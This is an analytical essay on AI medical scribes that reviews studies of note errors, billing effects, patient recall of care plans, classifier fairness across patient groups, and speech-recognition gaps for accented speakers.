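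A false entry under Objective is worrying because a doctor could reasonably trust an examination finding more than a patient's recollection. Fox and colleagues make this point about their telephone consultations, but they studied what the scribes wrote, not how later clinicians read it, so they can't say how many invented examinations would have changed a decision.

Readers take a statement in the Plan as the clinician's recommendation. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (Meijer and de Jong, 2026) describes two Amsterdam cardiologists' use of a scribe built into the Epic record system. After a patient told a cardiologist about earlier cancer treatment, the draft note included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". The cardiologists caught the error. If they had signed the note, another doctor could have mistaken the patient's history for a cardiologist's recommendation to continue chemotherapy.

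A misfiled statement can also spread through copying, because doctors often start a new note from an old one. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Wrenn and colleagues that found 54% to 78% duplication across successive notes in hospital records. That study predates AI scribes, which could reduce copying by producing a fresh draft for each visit or increase it by drawing on earlier notes.

Copying text from one note to the next makes an error harder to recognize. If an invented rash appears in three notes, it looks as if three separate examinations found it. The phrase "in two weeks" no longer refers to the right date when it is copied into a note a month later. Copying may also drop the words "patient thinks" from a patient's guess about a diagnosis.

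### Billing from the Assessment and Plan

In the United States, the note also supports the bill, and staff or software turn the visit into standard codes. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* explains that, under the 2021 rules, the code for an office visit depends on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or on the total time. An invented examination therefore probably adds less to a bill than it would have under the earlier rules. A drug recorded as prescribed when it was only discussed as an option could add more, because it makes the doctor's decisions look more complex.

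Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's own Medicare insurance, receive more money for members whose recorded diagnoses suggest they are sicker. If a doctor mentions diabetes only as something to test for and the scribe lists it as a diagnosis, the plan could receive extra money for a disease the patient may not have. The diagnosis would also appear in the patient's later records.

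Several studies have found more diagnoses or higher codes after clinics adopted scribes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite a study at a Texas cancer practice in which documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. At Riverside Health in Virginia, diagnoses that affect risk-based payments rose 14% per visit, and a standard measure of doctors' billed work rose 11%. The Riverside figures come from Abridge, which sells the scribe. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky argue that such increases may reflect real conditions that busy doctors used to leave out, which is plausible given how much ordinary notes omit.

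Trilliant Health, a data company, examined claims from six health systems that had announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the higher levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 12 to 20 points for new ones. This is weak evidence about scribes in particular, because the period began before most clinics had them, the coding rules changed partway through, and the study had no comparison group. Trilliant also couldn't tell whether the notes were more complete or more exaggerated, because claims don't include the conversations.

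Insurers and hospitals disagree over claims that AI raises billing costs, and both have a financial interest in the answer. According to Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, the Peterson Health Technology Institute reported that one health system had gained $1,004 in monthly revenue per provider, or about $12,000 a year. A study from Blue Cross Blue Shield, a group of insurers, found that AI-assisted coding had raised costs by $942 million through 2025, as Emerson (2026) reported in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*. The American Hospital Association, in its *Fact Sheet* (2026), called claims about AI and higher coding unsubstantiated, and pointed to an aging population and hospitals' legal duty to code correctly.

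The closest evidence of a gap between diagnosis and treatment comes from maternity care. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports an analysis in which many patients with a particular diagnosis code never received a transfusion or other appropriate treatment. This added about $22 million in spending from 2023 to 2024. The mismatch doesn't prove that the diagnoses were false, because a mild condition may need no treatment, and any error could have arisen in the coding rather than the note.

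Dai, Kvedar and Polsky recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note. These audits would distinguish fuller recording from exaggeration, which claims data can't do. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health has announced a study of scribes' effects on diagnoses, billing and spending, but it too will rely on Medicare claims. The school says patients are charged more for higher-level visits, so such errors may cost them money as well.

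Insurers have begun to respond in ways that could penalize incomplete notes. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically lowering many high-level visit claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the visit's complexity. A clinic whose scribe dropped the diagnosis, as Scribe A often did, might then be paid less than it had earned.

### Other AI tools that read the note

Software increasingly uses the record as an input. The Epic scribe in Amsterdam uses the patient's chart as well as the conversation, so when a doctor says "diuretic" it can fill in the documented prescription, furosemide 20 mg once daily. It may also suggest orders. Meijer and de Jong found that more context from the chart gave better notes, but they were describing experience in one clinic and didn't test what the scribe does when the chart is wrong. If an earlier note listed an antibiotic that a doctor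 had only discussed, the scribe could add its dose and make the error look more precise.

HLTH (2026), a health industry site, describes coding software that scans the whole chart for billable diagnoses that a doctor mentioned but never formally listed. Such software could recover the gastroenteritis that Scribe A left out, if another part of the record named it. It could also record a passing worry as a diagnosis, since the doctor may have left a condition off the list after ruling it out.

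Insurers' software reads documentation to decide in advance whether to pay for care. *Administrative AI* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute's report on a workshop with insurers, hospitals and developers, describes early systems that check a request against the insurer's criteria during the visit. Such a system might approve a back scan as soon as the documentation meets the requirements. If the insurer requires physical therapy first, a note that records planned therapy as completed could get the scan approved for a patient who doesn't qualify. If the note lists completed therapy only as a plan, the system could wrongly refuse the scan. The institute found these systems narrow and not yet ready for wide use, so this is more a near-term risk than a documented harm.

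AI checkers can inherit the same mistakes. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chung and colleagues in which a checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in generated hospital summaries. Such a checker can help find claims that the record doesn't support, but if the record describes an examination that never happened, a summary that repeats it will appear correct.

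A checker that compares the note with the visit transcript avoids this problem, but it is much worse at catching missing content than added or altered content. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, AI reviewers scored 0.79 to 0.94 at distinguishing notes with added or altered content from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance. They scored only 0.50 to 0.63 on notes with missing content. An ECG wrongly recorded as done is therefore more likely to trigger a warning than an omitted diagnosis of gastroenteritis.

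## Does showing patients the plan help them follow it?

However good the clinic's note is, the woman in the invented visit has to carry out the plan herself. She has to stop the lisinopril, start the losartan, replace the ibuprofen with acetaminophen and have a kidney blood test in two weeks.

Abridge built its classifier partly for patients. It sent users "takeaways", the parts of the conversation that the classifier had marked as relevant to their care plan, such as next steps and medication instructions. By January 2021 the company had delivered more than 90,000 of them, according to *Looking for Disparities in our Machine Learning Models* (Ferracane, 2021). Ferracane and Konam considered Plan the most important section for adherence (following the clinician's advice) because it can help patients fill a new prescription or book an appointment.

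For a takeaway to improve a patient's health, the classifier has to find the right utterances, and the patient has to read them, remember or understand something she would otherwise have lost, and act on it in a way that helps her. The version of the classifier that Abridge put into use was weak at finding the right utterances, with a Plan F1 of 0.245. Ferracane gives the number of takeaways sent, but no figures on what patients read, remembered or did.

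Ferracane writes that showing patients these utterances can improve their recall and understanding of the plan. Ferracane and Konam make the same claim and cite Schloss and Konam, who tested the classifier on transcripts and did not show its output to patients. Schloss and Konam write that summaries of conversations can improve patients' recall and understanding, and that better knowledge of a care plan "may be associated with improved health outcomes". They tested neither claim, and supported the first by citing older research on how much patients forget.

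### How much do patients forget?

Papers on this subject often repeat that patients immediately forget 40% to 80% of what a clinician tells them, and that about half of what they remember is wrong. Kessels (2003) gives both figures in a passage quoted on the health-information forum HIFA. If both were generally true, patients would leave remembering only 10% to 30% of the information correctly.

Schloss and Konam credit the first figure to a 1996 paper by McGuire and the second, which they give as 48%, to *Patient information recall in a rheumatology clinic* by Anderson, Dodman and colleagues (1979). The 1979 paper is five pages long and covers one kind of clinic, so it is weak evidence for a rule about all patients. The range of 40% to 80% is so wide that the amount forgotten must depend heavily on circumstances.

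*What factors affect patients' recall of general practitioners' advice?* reports that its data did not confirm the estimate that patients forget 40% to 80% of medical information. The study included only patients with a single health problem, which probably made remembering easier. Even so, patients given four instructions would almost certainly fail to recall one or two of them.

In *New prescriptions*, medical students sat in on 117 visits to six family doctors, and the researchers interviewed the patients immediately afterwards. On average, patients recalled 86% of what the doctor had told them about a new drug, and 64% of patients recalled all of it. Recall was much lower in *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?*, where patients could repeat only 27.8% of the doctor's utterances straight after a discharge talk. The talks averaged about 37 utterances, so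 patients repeated about ten.

*Factors associated with patient recall of key information* (Laws, Lee and colleagues, 2018) is the most useful study for judging takeaways. The researchers recorded 189 visits by 101 patients to two cardiology clinics and a kidney clinic. Research assistants listed the decisions and recommendations in each visit and phoned the patient about a week later. They first asked what the patient remembered, then prompted for anything the patient had not mentioned.

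Patients accurately recalled 49% of the items without help and another 36% with a prompt. They got the other 15% wrong or could not recall them. Wrong or partly wrong memories affected only about 10% of all items, far below the "half" in the popular figure. These patients may have remembered more than most, since they had agreed to a recording and were expecting the call. Laws and colleagues also think their estimate is slightly too high, because the research assistants left some items off their lists.

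| Source of the figure | What patients had to recall | When | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New prescriptions* | Facts about a new drug | Immediately | 86% |
| Three studies from 1965 to 1976 | The doctor's statements | Five minutes to two weeks later | 50% to 63% |
| Laws and colleagues | Decisions and recommendations | About a week later | 49% unprompted, 85% including prompted recall |
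| *Does information structuring improve recall of discharge information?* | Every utterance in a discharge talk | Immediately | 27.8% |

The three older studies come from the literature review in *Patient-Reported Use of Personalized Video Recordings to Improve Neurosurgical Patient-Provider Communication*.

Much of the variation in estimates of how much patients forget comes from what the researchers counted. A patient who remembers "blood test in two weeks" has recalled the whole decision but perhaps only one of the four utterances that mentioned it. How the researchers defined "forgotten" matters as much. In the study by Laws and colleagues, patients did not accurately recall 51% of the decisions without a prompt, which fits the commonly cited range. But a reminder failed for only 15% of the decisions, which is the more relevant figure for Abridge because it was selling reminders.

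Patients need the whole plan, however, and remembering all of it is much harder than remembering most of it. The neurosurgery paper cites a 1966 review by Ley in which 81.8% of patients given two statements remembered both, but only 3.0% of those given seven or more remembered them all. The visits Laws and colleagues recorded contained about seven decisions and recommendations each.

### What a reminder can do

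Based on figures from Laws and colleagues, a patient in a visit with seven decisions would recall between three and four of them unaided a week later. Takeaways could help with the remaining 3.6 or so. By the earlier estimate, the best classifier has a 36% chance of showing her an instruction that the doctor gave once, and an 83% chance if the doctor gave it four times. At those rates, it would show her between 1.3 and 3.0 of the decisions she had forgotten. This rough calculation assumes that the classifier doesn't tend to miss the same things as the patient, but both may well do worse with instructions that the doctor mentions briefly.

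PatientEngagementHIT's *Patient Recall Suffers as Patients Remember Half of Health Info* quotes Laws and colleagues as saying that the forgotten items included changes in dose, advice to eat less salt, and instructions to seek medical help if certain symptoms appeared.

Doctors reviewed the key decisions at the end of only 27 of the 189 visits, so most recordings had no closing summary to help the patient or a classifier. Researchers often recommend "teach-back", in which patients repeat the plan in their own words, but it happened only ten times in the whole study. Patients without a high school diploma recalled 38% of items freely and accurately, compared with 65% for college graduates. Patients with longer lists of decisions tended to recall less, but only if they were less educated, so these patients may benefit most from a good reminder.

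Some evidence suggests that sorting information by type also helps. When Ley, Bradshaw and Eaves grouped medical information into labeled categories, recall improved first among volunteers in a laboratory and then among patients in general practice. This is the closest support for the idea that section labels help patients. But "Plan" is a single label for drugs, tests and appointments, so a list of takeaways under that heading would not separate them. The finer subsections in Krishna and colleagues' pipeline, such as "prescriptions and therapeutics", would be closer to what Ley and colleagues tested.

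A classifier also can't extract information the doctor never gave the patient. In *New prescriptions*, the doctors explained the drug's purpose in every visit, but said how often to take it in only 82% of visits and how much to take in 76%. For patients who weren't told, the pharmacy label would be more useful than a perfect set of takeaways.

Even a correctly labeled Plan utterance can be a poor reminder. Schloss and Konam's examples of Plan utterances include a doctor who wants to see a patient in four weeks for a heart tracing, and a patient who asks, "Okay, so I should come back in 6 weeks?" Both labels are correct by the annotators' rules, and the two lines may come from different visits. But a patient who received only the question could book for the wrong week. A highlight would be safer if it came from the doctor's words or included the reply.

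Patients could instead get a recording of the whole conversation. The neurosurgery paper relies on patients' own reports of using the video recordings they received. *Sharing Annotated Audio Recordings of Clinic Visits With Patients* is the protocol for a system that adds annotations to the audio, an idea close to Abridge's, and has no results yet on how the system affects patients. According to the protocol, a US federal program for electronic records already required clinics to provide a written summary within three days of a visit. A fair test of takeaways would compare them with that summary, since many patients who get takeaways would otherwise get it.

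### From remembering to understanding and acting

A patient can repeat an instruction accurately without understanding it. *Strategies for improving the quality of verbal patient and family education* describes a study at two teaching hospitals in which about 78% of emergency patients misunderstood at least one part of their visit, but only about 20% reported any difficulty, so most of them would have had no reason to ask for an explanation. McCarthy, Waite and Curtis (2012) found in *What did the doctor say?* that patients with poor health literacy often misunderstood spoken instructions. Earlier research had linked poor health literacy to trouble with written ones.

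A takeaway that repeats the doctor's exact words may not help patients who didn't understand them the first time. A patient told "I want you to stop the lisinopril today" has to know which of her pills is lisinopril, and the box may show a brand name. Rewriting the instruction in plain language could help her more, but a program that does this can introduce errors.

The evidence is weakest on whether better recall makes patients follow the plan. A patient who has forgotten her blood test may still go if the laboratory texts her, so Laws and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue that people who don't understand and remember instructions have no chance of following them. Remembering is also far from enough. The same patient might remember the test but skip it because she can't get time off work, or go back to ibuprofen because acetaminophen doesn't help her knee.

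*Sharing Annotated Audio Recordings* states that patients with better recall also follow treatment and manage their illness better. This association could arise even if recall had no effect, because better-educated patients remembered much more in the study by Laws and colleagues and may also find it easier to pay for drugs and get to appointments. *What factors affect patients' recall* mentions, as an assumption, that 40% to 50% of patients fail to carry out advice properly because they don't recall it.

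None of the scribe studies described so far measured whether patients followed their plans. Fox and colleagues and Anderson and colleagues used actors or simulated visits, so there were no real prescriptions to fill. Taylor and colleagues studied real visits but asked the physicians about their drafts, and the billing studies counted codes and payments. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes a similar gap in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). It reports that a study across nine services in London found shorter appointments and more contact between patients and doctors, but it also quotes the Nuffield Trust, a health research institute, as saying there is "very little understanding of the outcomes".

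A convincing trial would randomly assign patients to receive the usual summary or the usual summary plus takeaways. Researchers would then check pharmacy and laboratory records to see who filled the prescription and took the test. Asking patients whether the takeaways were helpful would be easier, but patients could like the takeaways and still not follow the plan.

### Instructions written by a language model

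Scribes built on large language models can write the woman a short letter instead of quoting the conversation. The letter can say which pill to stop, which to start and when to have the blood test. It could avoid some problems of the takeaways by merging utterances 9 and 10 and leaving out a patient's mistaken repetition. The public is a little more wary of such letters than of notes. In a survey of 4,039 British adults that Healthwatch England commissioned in April 2026, 45% were comfortable with scribes recording, transcribing and summarizing, while 37% were comfortable with scribes creating letters after an appointment.

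The errors in the letter depend on where the model gets its information. Amazon's Connect Health works from the finished note, so the patient benefits from any corrections the clinician has made. But if the blood test is missing from the note, it will be missing from the letter too, and the patient can't discover the omission by comparing them.

Included Health's scribe writes the instructions from the transcript instead. In its mock consultation, the note and the instructions named different rehydration drinks. A patient who received both could have noticed this, but might not have known which to believe. Separate drafts also give the doctor two texts to check. A scribe could combine the two approaches by writing the instructions from the transcript and automatically comparing them with the signed note, so that the doctor only needs to look at the differences.

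### When the plan is wrong or incomplete

A wrong instruction can be worse than none, because a patient with a neat written plan has less reason to phone the clinic than a patient without one. If the woman's summary listed starting losartan but omitted stopping lisinopril, she might take both.

Fox and colleagues' audit of three commercial scribes included ten findings, from four consultations, in which a note turned an urgent warning into routine follow-up. All three scribes made this error. In one consultation, the doctor named sudden weight gain as a reason to get in touch urgently, but Scribe A's note attached it to the instruction about booking the next appointment. A patient who followed that note would wait until the appointment to report the symptom. The panel of AI reviewers rated seven of the ten findings as highly important.

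A SOAP-section classifier would not prevent this error. "Call us straight away if your weight jumps" and "book a visit for next month" both belong under Plan, so correct labels would still group urgent instructions with routine ones. A product that shows patients the plan needs a separate category for warnings, or at least a rule that keeps each warning with its instructions. Patients need this help because Laws and colleagues found that they forgot instructions about when to seek care, among others.

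Another 16 findings, from eight consultations, were about missing advice on staying off work or getting a sick note. Eleven came from Scribe A and five from Scribe B. In one case, the doctor told a patient not to go to work until the problem was sorted out, but the plan didn't mention it. The panel rated only three of the 16 as highly important. That is reasonable for a later doctor reading the chart, but a patient may need the record to support her absence, so an audit that asked patients what mattered would probably rank these omissions higher.

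Some errors change the treatment. Scribe C replaced Cetraben, a moisturizing cream the doctor had prescribed, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. A patient reading the note at home might notice the mistake if she already had the cream, or might buy the tablets.

These were notes on simulated visits, but similar errors have reached real patients in England. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, following a Guardian report, describes cases from an August 2026 warning by Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog. One scribe left out a consultant's instruction for the patient to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. Another recorded a doctor telling a patient to keep taking Prozac, an antidepressant the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. A third replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name.

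In the most alarming case, the scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", and the patient believed the test had found demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. One missing word would hardly affect the speech-recognition word error rate.

The Next Web argues that patients in these cases were misled only by real sentences that came out slightly wrong, never by invented facts. That fits the missing "null", but the Prozac instruction was invented. Better speech recognition might have kept the "null", but it would not stop a language model from adding advice to continue a drug.

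The cases can't show how common such errors are, because Healthwatch England collected 44 stories through a survey that people chose to answer, and those with a bad experience had more reason to take part. One patient said the clinic's letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians.

### Patients as error-finders

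Healthwatch England heard from several patients who had spotted mistakes that a health professional had missed. Patients are well placed to catch some kinds of error because they know their own name and sex, whether they take Prozac, and whether a doctor examined them or only spoke to them by phone. Fox and colleagues found many errors of these types, and a patient could correct most of them in seconds.

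Patients are much less likely to notice a missing instruction, because they have to remember it to know it is missing. If the note omits the kidney blood test, the woman will notice only if she recalls the test without help, and Laws and colleagues found that patients recalled about half of the decisions this way. A summary helps most when it contains something the patient has forgotten, so the most harmful omissions are also the hardest for patients to detect. AI reviewers have the same weakness. Asking patients to check notes would therefore leave many omissions in place even if every patient did it.

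Checking a diagnosis can also take medical knowledge. One of Healthwatch England's respondents, a health professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected. Someone without that background might have accepted it. The patient found the episode traumatic, so relying on patients to check summaries can cause distress that an error count doesn't measure.

Patients also need to know when a doctor has used an AI scribe so that they can check its notes. In the April 2026 survey, 2,795 people had had an appointment in the previous year, and nearly 90% of them were not aware of an AI scribe being used at any appointment. Many of their doctors probably didn't use one, but others may have used one without mentioning it. Healthwatch England wants clinics to tell patients in advance that a scribe will be used and whom to contact about errors.

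In a March 2025 survey of 1,800 adults in England, 23% had noticed something wrong or missing in their medical records, according to Pharmacy Business' *1 in 4 adults have spotted errors in their NHS medical records*. The survey wasn't about AI, and Healthwatch England, which commissioned it, blamed inaccurate note-taking by staff and poor links between services.

| What people who had noticed a problem reported | Share of them |
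|---|---|
| A diagnosed condition was missing | 29% |
| Information about their medication was wrong | 16% |
| The record listed a condition they didn't have | 9% |
| The record listed a treatment they had never received | 9% |
| They had struggled to convince staff of a problem not in the record | 20% |
| They had missed an important test or treatment | 13% |
| They had received incorrect or inappropriate medication | 10% |
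| The error had not affected them | 17% |

The percentages apply to about 414 people, so the 13% who missed a test or treatment were about 54 people, or 3% of everyone surveyed. These are the respondents' own accounts, and nobody checked them against the records. The 23% doesn't measure how many records contain errors, because it leaves out everyone who never looked, as Healthwatch England acknowledged, and covers a lifetime of records instead of single notes.

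In the survey, a fifth of respondents who had noticed a problem had also struggled to convince staff of something the record didn't mention. A patient who says her doctor told her to have a blood test faces a similar difficulty if the note doesn't mention one. If the clinic has deleted the recording, her only evidence against the signed note is her memory.

### From plan to draft orders

Software can also act on the plan. It could turn "get a kidney blood test in two weeks" into a draft laboratory order for the doctor to approve, or a task for the clinic's staff. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers tools that handle workflow as well as documentation, and Healthwatch England describes scribes moving on to prompting professionals to arrange follow-up tests or scans. The Epic scribe that Meijer and de Jong used in Amsterdam may also suggest orders.

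This approach depends less on the patient's memory, although she still has to turn up. Once the laboratory has the order, it can send her a reminder, and the clinic can see if she hasn't come. Of everything software might do with a plan, this looks the most likely to improve follow-through, but that judgment is based on how the steps work, not on a trial.

Making a complete list of tasks is difficult even for people. Research assistants in the study by Laws and colleagues, working from recordings under time pressure, overlooked 12.6% of the medical decisions that coders later found in the transcripts. Most of these were promises by the doctor to do something later, decisions put off to another day, or a patient's agreement to have a procedure elsewhere. These items matter most on a task list, because nothing happens during the visit to remind anyone of them.

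The best system in the MEDIQA-OE competition reached an F1 of 0.818 for finding doctors' orders in simulated visits. Visits in the study by Laws and colleagues averaged 4.9 medical decisions. If a system had an 82% chance of finding each of five orders, independently of the others, it would find all five in about 37% of visits. Newer models may do better, but a clinic that came to rely on the drafts would still need another way to notice missing orders.

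Errors in the note become more serious when software acts on them. From the notes in Fox and colleagues' audit, software could draft two orders where both antibiotics were listed as prescribed, and would draft none for the ECG recorded as already done. A doctor or pharmacist would probably question two antibiotics for one infection. The missing ECG is harder to catch because there is no draft order to question, and the patient may be the only person who still expects the test.

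## Does the classifier work equally well for all patients?

A classifier can have a good average score and still work badly for some group of patients. Ferracane and Konam checked for this in the classifier that picked out Abridge's takeaways. They used the same 5,000 visits on which it had a Plan F1 of 0.245, none of which were in its training data.

The researchers chose seven attributes that earlier research had linked to worse medical care: race or ethnicity, gender, socioeconomic status, age, obesity, mental health and location. From these they defined 18 disadvantaged groups, including combinations such as Black women, and compared each with an advantaged group. Some definitions were crude. A weight of 250 pounds or more counted as obesity, and a visit to a psychiatrist counted as mental illness. The 18 groups and five labels gave 90 comparisons.

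### Three measures of a gap

Two of the measures use the true positive rate (TPR), which is another name for recall. One of these also uses the false positive rate (FPR), the share of utterances outside a section that the classifier wrongly puts in it. With $d$ for the disadvantaged group and $a$ for the advantaged one, the average odds difference is

$$\text{AOD} = \frac{(\text{FPR}_d - \text{FPR}_a) + (\text{TPR}_d - \text{TPR}_a)}{2}$$

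and the equal opportunity ratio is

$$\text{EOR} = \frac{\text{TPR}_d}{\text{TPR}_a}$$

The third measure starts from the false omission rate (FOR). Of the utterances that the classifier leaves out of a section, this is the share that belonged in it:

$$\text{FOR} = \frac{\text{FN}}{\text{FN} + \text{TN}}, \qquad \text{FORR} = \frac{\text{FOR}_a}{\text{FOR}_d}$$

FN is the number of utterances wrongly left out of a section, and TN is the number correctly left out. If the classifier leaves 200 utterances out of the Plan and 5 of them belonged there, the false omission rate is 2.5%. The ratio divides the advantaged group's rate by the disadvantaged group's rate, so a value below 1 means that disadvantaged patients have the higher rate.

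| Measure | Equal treatment | Favors the advantaged group | Favors the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOD | 0 | Below −0.1 | Above 0.1 |
| EOR | 1 | Below 0.8 | Above 1.25 |
| FORR | 1 | Below 0.8 | Above 1.25 |

The thresholds come from US employment discrimination guidelines, so they aren't specifically related to the harm of missing a medical instruction. The AOD is also poorly suited to this purpose because it counts a higher false positive rate as a benefit. If the classifier found fewer of a group's real instructions but highlighted more of its small talk, the two differences could cancel out.

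### What crossed the thresholds

Ferracane and Konam found a statistically significant gap that favored the advantaged group and crossed a threshold in seven of the 90 comparisons, each on only one measure. They then left certain medical specialties out of the disadvantaged group's data. The results are in the last column.

| Section | Disadvantaged group | Compared with | Measure | Specialty omitted | New value |
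|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Asian | White | FORR 0.69 | Cardiology, ophthalmology | 0.83 |
| Plan | Hispanic women | White men | FORR 0.71 | Allergy | 0.82 |
| Plan | Incarcerated | Living at home | FORR 0.71 | Infectious disease | 0.82 |
| Objective | Uninsured | Privately insured | FORR 0.67 | Infectious disease | 1.71 |
| Objective | Aged 65 or over | Aged 18 to 64 | FORR 0.69 | Ophthalmology | 0.75 |
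| None | Black | White | EOR 0.78 | Not tested | |
| None | Black women | White men | EOR 0.76 | Not tested | |

A FORR of 0.69 means that the false omission rate for Asian patients was 1/0.69, or about 1.45, times the rate for White patients. For Hispanic women and incarcerated patients, it was about 1.4 times the rate of the comparison group. Ferracane and Konam did not publish the rates themselves, so the rates for Asian and White patients could be 1.45% and 1%, or 7.25% and 5%.

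The full results also contain nine comparisons that crossed a threshold the other way, three of them for the Plan. Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, had a FORR of 1.69 against privately insured patients. Psychiatrists' patients had 1.54 and nursing-home residents 1.32. For the Plan, as many gaps favored the disadvantaged group as the advantaged one. This doesn't look like a systematic bias against disadvantaged patients, but the classifier still works less well for the groups on the wrong side of each gap.

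The list of seven leaves out one worrying result. For the Objective section, the classifier's recall for incarcerated patients was only 0.63 times its recall for people living at home, and all three measures crossed their thresholds. Ferracane and Konam excluded this result because it was based on 75 utterances. That was fair, but several of the results they kept are also fragile. At 230 utterances per visit, the incarcerated group amounts to about 35 visits and the uninsured group to about 54. Leaving out one specialty moved the uninsured group's ratio from 0.67 to 1.71, from well below the lower threshold to well above the upper one. A handful of visits probably caused this swing.

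Ferracane and Konam did not pursue the gaps for "none" because they saw little benefit to patients in labeling chitchat correctly. But when the classifier mislabels a "none" utterance as Plan, the patient gets an irrelevant highlight. Black patients may therefore have received more irrelevant highlights, even though the classifier found their Plan utterances about as often as White patients'.

### Does the type of visit explain the gaps?

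For each gap, Ferracane and Konam looked for phrases that usually signal a section and were less common in the disadvantaged group's visits. For the Plan, these included "blood" and "blood work". They inferred that the groups saw different kinds of doctors, and found that cardiologists accounted for 5.3% of Asian patients' Plan utterances and 3.6% of White patients'. When they left out the specialties that were more common in each group, all three Plan ratios returned to the permitted range.

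The explanation fits the Asian group best, since the classifier did worse on cardiology and ophthalmology visits regardless of the patient's race. It fits the Hispanic and incarcerated groups less well, because allergy visits were harder to classify only among Hispanic patients, and infectious-disease visits were not harder across the two groups in the incarcerated comparison. Omitting the specialties also shrank the gaps without closing them. At the new ratios of 0.82 and 0.83, the disadvantaged group's false omission rate is still about 1.2 times as high as the other group's.

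There is a simpler reason why the type of visit could matter. The false omission rate rises with the share of a visit that is about the plan, even if the classifier is equally good for everyone. If $s$ is the share of utterances that belong to the Plan, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{FOR} = \frac{s(1-r)}{s(1-r) + (1-s)(1-f)}$$

Suppose the classifier has a recall of 0.30 and a false positive rate of 0.03 for both groups. If 3.3% of the first group's utterances belong to the Plan, as in the whole validation set, that group's false omission rate is 2.4%. If 4.8% of the second group's utterances do, its rate is 3.5%. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.68, slightly more extreme than any of the three Plan gaps. The ratio is also 0.68 with a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.16, which would also fit the published F1.

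This explanation is inferred from arithmetic, since Ferracane and Konam did not report the Plan share for each group, but their other figures fit it. The classifier's recall for Asian patients' Plan utterances was 0.97 times its recall for White patients', and the average odds difference (AOD) was 0.00. Unless recall was very high, the difference in false omissions must have come mostly from Asian patients having a larger share of Plan utterances. Recall was the same for psychiatrists' patients as for everyone else, but their false omission rate ratio (FORR) was 1.54, as one would expect if psychiatric visits contain fewer instructions.

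The explanation matters for fixing the problem, because if cardiology is the difficulty, Abridge would do better to collect more cardiology visits than more visits by Asian patients. It matters much less to patients, who are missing the same instructions whatever the cause. With a recall of 0.30, the classifier would miss about 5 Plan utterances in a 230-utterance visit if they make up 3.3% of the visit, and about 8 if they make up 4.8%. The proportion missed is the same, but the second patient has more to remember and more that could go wrong. She is worse off if the extra utterances are separate instructions, but may not be if they only repeat the others.

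In her account for Abridge, Ferracane called the study one part of a broader picture and said the company planned regular audits. The largest part the study left out was speech recognition. People had transcribed all the recordings, so the audit could not detect cases where a patient's accent or illness would have caused errors in an automatic transcript before it reached the classifier.

### Accents and dialects

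Speech recognizers make more errors for some speakers than for others. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested four recognizers on recordings of home-care patients in New York. With Amazon's general recognizer, the median word error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. With Amazon's medical version, the rates were 54% and 37%. Whisper, OpenAI's open model, had high error rates for both groups, at 75% and 72%. The study compared only ten patients, five in each group, so a few unusual speakers could have shifted the results.

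Short remarks were the hardest to recognize. Amazon's general speech recognizer had an average error rate of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words, partly because it assigned them to the wrong speaker. Patients often confirm or question a plan in remarks that short.

Recognizers have improved since then, but the gaps remain. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), the ten best systems had error rates of 4.38% to 6.96% on native English speakers and 6.58% to 12.96% on non-native ones. Across the systems compared, the gap ranged from 2.15 to 8.04 percentage points. A non-native speaker who says 1,000 words in a visit would therefore have roughly 20 to 80 more transcription errors than a native speaker, depending on which recognizer the clinic's supplier chose.

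In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) looked for causes of this bias in 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. They studied two regular features of the dialect. Speakers may drop "is" or "are", as in "She happy", or shorten final consonants, so that "test" becomes "tes". Dropping the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while shortening the consonants mostly affected the word itself. Larger or better-trained models made fewer errors overall but didn't consistently handle either feature better. Mojarad and Tang also cite a 2026 evaluation of 16 speech recognizers released between 2021 and 2025, in which the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents did not reliably shrink.

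A shortened consonant could affect a note. If a patient says "I stopped the lisinopril" and the recognizer transcribes it as "I stop the lisinopril", the past tense is lost, and the classifier or language model has to infer from context whether she has already stopped.

Many accent-related transcription errors may never reach the note, because the language model can often repair the transcript. In *Accents Still Confuse AI*, Whisper made significantly more errors on clinical texts read by non-native speakers, but the difference disappeared after GPT-4o cleaned up the transcripts. Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, tested one scribe's finished notes and found no significant difference in errors between accents, whether the patient or the doctor had the accent. Most of the errors were omissions. Doctors with Chinese and Indian accents had the highest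 median, at three omissions per note, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. According to *Clinical AI scribes face speech variability test*, a summary of the study, the accent test covered 70 consultations and mostly used synthetic voices chosen to be intelligible. The voices all read the same scripts, so the test covered differences in pronunciation but not in grammar, which had the larger effect in Mojarad and Tang's data. The transcripts also contained errors in final sounds that affected negation. "Can" and "can't" differ mainly in their final sound, and a language model can't always tell from context which one the patient meant.

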